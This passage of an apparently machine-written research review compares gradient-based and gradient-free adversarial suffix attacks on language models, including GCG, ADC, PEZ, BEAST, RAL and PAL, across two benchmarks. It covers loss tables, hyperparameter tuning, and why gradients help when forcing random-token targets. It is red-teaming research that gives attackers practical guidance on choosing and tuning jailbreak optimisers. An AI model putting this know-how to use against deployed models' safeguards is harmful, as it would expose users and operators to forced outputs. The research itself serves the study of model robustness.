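| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
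| Simplex descent | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Genetic algorithm | 10.76 | 8.66 | 14.76 | 9.97 | 8.43 | 10.51 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| Random search | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| BEAST | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 | 13.58 |

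(The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten target tokens, but values this low only make sense as averages per token.)

A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% for each target token, so the model would almost never output all ten in a row. Most of the table therefore compares partial progress towards producing the target. ADC on Gemma-2 is the exception, since its loss of 0.27 corresponds to 76% per token.

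A model that assigns equal probability to all of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000. Random search ended only slightly below that value, and BEAST ended above it. For Gemma, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, the value is 12.5, and the bottom five methods in the table all ended above it on the 7B model. Losses can exceed these values because a language model assigns most of its probability to a few tokens, which leaves less than an equal share for a random one.

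### Why relaxations came out both well and badly

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking, relaxations did worse than almost every other method, whereas two relaxations in *Claudini* had nearly the same mean loss as GCG. Much of this difference comes from the choice of methods. The only relaxations Ben-Tov and Sharif tested were GBDA and PEZ, which also did badly on random tokens. They didn't test simplex descent or ADC. Their result therefore shows that GBDA and PEZ are weak on language models, but not that relaxation is a poor approach in general.

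Simplex descent was close to GCG on each of the five models, and lower on two. Geisler and colleagues had reported that it could be up to ten times faster than GCG at the same level of success. *Claudini* found no such advantage at equal FLOPs on random targets, but it changed the method slightly by giving all target tokens equal weight. By default, the first token has five times the weight of the last, which suits targets whose opening matters most.

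ADC's mean loss is similar to GCG's for a different reason. Its losses ranged from 0.27 to 8.62 and were lower than GCG's on three models and higher on two, with a slightly higher mean. Its loss on Gemma-2 was the lowest of any method in the study, including the tuned and newly designed ones. An attacker who could try both methods on the target would learn more from that than from the mean loss or the number of models on which each did better.

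Part of the spread comes from the benchmark's fixed FLOP budget. Gemma-2 has about 2 billion weights and the other models have 7 or 8 billion, so the same budget allows three to four times as many steps on Gemma-2. GCG, MAC, GBDA and PEZ also had their lowest losses on Gemma-2. But the extra steps can't explain the whole spread, because random search and BEAST did worse on Gemma-2 than on Qwen-2.5, which is more than three times as large.

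### How much tuning changes

*Claudini* also tested how much a method gains from better settings. For each of 25 methods, the team ran 100 trials on Qwen-2.5 with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. They then tested the 12 methods that performed best after tuning on new random targets and on all five models.

Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26. With default settings, seven methods had a lower loss than GCG, and the best of them reached 3.23. Tuning alone thus gave GCG nearly all the improvement that the best published refinement achieved with its defaults. If a paper compares its own tuned method with GCG's original settings, a gain of this size could come entirely from the tuning rather than the new idea.

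The settings did not always carry over to other models or targets. The last two columns of the table average the losses on the four models that Optuna did not use. I-GCG is GCG with both of Li and colleagues' changes to the backward pass, and TAO is the method of Xu, Li and colleagues that ranks candidates by direction first.

| Method | Qwen-2.5, default | Qwen-2.5, tuned | Other models, default | Other models, tuned |
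|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 5.32 | 3.63 | 2.75 |
| MAC | 6.18 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| I-GCG | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 2.58 |
| TAO | 5.16 | 5.55 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 5.24 | 3.43 | 6.23 |

ADC improved a lot on Qwen-2.5 but became much worse on the other models, so its overall mean rose from 4.47 to 6.03. A relaxation needs a step size and a schedule for concentrating its weights, and the best values may depend on how steep the loss is in a particular model. GCG needs no step size because it always swaps whole tokens. This could explain why GCG's settings transferred better, but *Claudini* did not test that explanation. TAO got worse even on Qwen-2.5, which suggests that Optuna found settings that suited the targets in its trials but not new ones.

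Tuning also changed the order of the methods. Without tuning, TAO was well ahead of GCG, with a mean of 3.26 against 4.43, but with tuning it fell slightly behind, at 3.46 against 3.26. I-GCG and MAC kept their lead over GCG, with tuned means of 2.51 and 2.74.

An AI agent that could rewrite the methods as well as change their settings reduced the loss further. Two of its versions had a mean loss of 1.85 after 100 experiments in total. The version with the lowest loss on Qwen-2.5 (0.27) had a loss of 4.49 on Llama-2, worse than the 4.15 that GCG reached with default settings. The agent had worked on Llama-2 for 44 of its experiments, so a method can still perform poorly on a model used to develop it.

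Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune their methods for each model. Most settings came from the original papers, but AutoPrompt and ARCA took some of theirs from GCG, and QCG evaluated 1,024 candidates per step instead of 8,192 to save computation. GCG and PAL are about one and a half ranks apart, and the gains from tuning in *Claudini* suggest that a difference this small could disappear if both had their best settings. Ben-Tov and Sharif interpret PAL's lead as a sign that these methods are sensitive to small changes.

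### What the gradient adds

RAL nearly tied with GCG, which suggests that the gradient hardly matters, but on random tokens the best method without gradients had a mean loss 6 points higher than GCG's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the random-token test included neither RAL nor any version of GCG with a random shortlist. Both benchmarks included random search and BEAST, which did worse than GCG each time.

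Comparing RAL with GCG doesn't isolate the gradient either. RAL evaluates 32 candidates per step and GCG 512, so RAL takes 16 steps for each of GCG's. This alone can be a large advantage when improving swaps are common, as the earlier hit-rate calculation showed. PAL is a better comparison because RAL differs from it only in the random numbers and the number of candidates. PAL's lead of about two ranks is significant, even though RAL takes four times as many steps. This suggests the gradient helps even with ordinary sentences, unless 128 candidates per step work better than 32.

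Computing the gradient takes about as many operations as checking three candidates. With $c$ candidates per step, it pays for itself if it increases the progress per step by more than

$$\frac{6N}{2Nc} = \frac{3}{c}$$

This is 9% for 32 candidates and 0.6% for 512. An attacker who already has the model's weights can therefore gain from a gradient that is only slightly better than chance, even if the gain is far too small to detect with a 180-task benchmark.

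Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that random shortlists did about as well as gradient-ranked ones when both used the same number of steps and candidates. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report a similar result for one model in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Shortlist size therefore can't be the only reason random shortlists sometimes do about as well.

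A larger shortlist is not necessarily better when computation is limited. *GlitchMiner* argues that AutoPrompt and GCG rely on large batches to make up for inaccurate gradients. But PAL ranked above GCG with a quarter as many candidates, so under a fixed budget extra steps can help more than extra candidates. PAL's other changes to the sampling may also have contributed to its higher ranking.

The results on random tokens are better evidence that gradient quality matters. The untuned method with the lowest mean loss, 3.23, was GCG with only the first of Li and colleagues' changes to the backward pass. This change can help only by improving the shortlist. It lowered the loss on four of the five models, with the largest drop on Qwen-2.5, from 7.62 to 4.05. After tuning, its advantage over GCG shrank from 1.20 to 0.29, but I-GCG, which also uses the second change, still had a mean loss 0.75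 lower than GCG's.

### Possible reasons for the wide gap on random tokens

The smaller budget in *Claudini* is an unlikely cause, because the ranking in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark after 10¹⁷ FLOPs was almost the same as the final one. Differences in the models are harder to rule out, because the two benchmarks share no models.

The type of target seems a more likely reason. Once the first few words of a fluent reply are in place, the model assigns high probability to most of the rest, so many different triggers may be able to start it. Ten random tokens don't follow from one another in this way. The losses are consistent with this explanation, as GCG reached an average of about 0.6 with ordinary sentences as targets on the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, compared with 5.04 with random tokens on the older Gemma 7B.

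If useful swaps are rare, a gradient that ranks them highly makes a large difference. Suppose only the ten target tokens are useful, each at any of the 15 positions. In Gemma's vocabulary, these make up 150 of 3.84 million possible swaps, and a random shortlist of 512 has about a 2% chance of containing one. If the gradient puts all ten among its top 256 tokens at every position, only 3,840 swaps are left to draw from, and almost every batch of 512 would contain several useful ones. This would hold even if the gradient ranked the other 255,990 tokens no better than chance. Cardoso and colleagues found a similar pattern in feature visualization, where the largest gains came from a few of the gradient's highest-ranked tokens.

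This explanation remains conjecture, because neither benchmark measured how many swaps would have lowered the loss. If it is correct, search without gradients should fall further behind as the vocabulary grows, but the evidence is mixed. The gap between random search and GCG was 11.0 and 12.4 on the two Gemma models, which have the largest vocabularies, and no more than 6.1 on the others. But the gap was 5.7 on Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 4.4 on Qwen-2.5, which has about 152,000.

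The permitted tokens also differed. Ben-Tov and Sharif excluded special tokens and all tokens with characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation marks. When the target is an English sentence, this leaves a random search with fewer useless candidates to try. *Claudini* allowed the whole vocabulary, including tokens from other writing systems. This may have been necessary because the random targets also contain such tokens. Nobody has tested how much Ben-Tov and Sharif's restriction contributes to RAL's good result.

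Poor settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap between random search and GCG. All 12 tuned methods tested on new targets use gradients, so we don't know how much tuning would help random search. But random search would have to lower its mean loss by 7.9 to match untuned GCG, and the largest gain from tuning among the 12 was about 1.5.

*Claudini* removed the parts of each method that serve only to get past a model's refusals, and warns that methods that depend on those parts may rank poorly as a result. Random search lost its prompt template, its prepared starting string and its focus on the first target token. Ben-Tov and Sharif also started it from random tokens and used the loss over the whole target, so those two changes can hardly explain why it did so much worse in *Claudini*. BEAST gained from the adaptation because it could repeat its search with new samples until the computation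 budget ran out.

BEAST has a more basic problem with random tokens because it samples each new token from the model's predictions. If a useful token has a probability of one in a million, the 225 samples at each position have about a 0.02% chance of including it. Other searches without gradients can avoid this problem by choosing a shortlist at random, which gives every token the same chance regardless of the probability the model assigns it.

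A direct test would run GCG with random and gradient-ranked shortlists of several sizes on both kinds of target, using the same models, permitted tokens and FLOPs. If the gap is wide because improvements are rare, the two kinds of shortlist should perform about equally well on ordinary sentences and differ more as random tokens replace more of the words.
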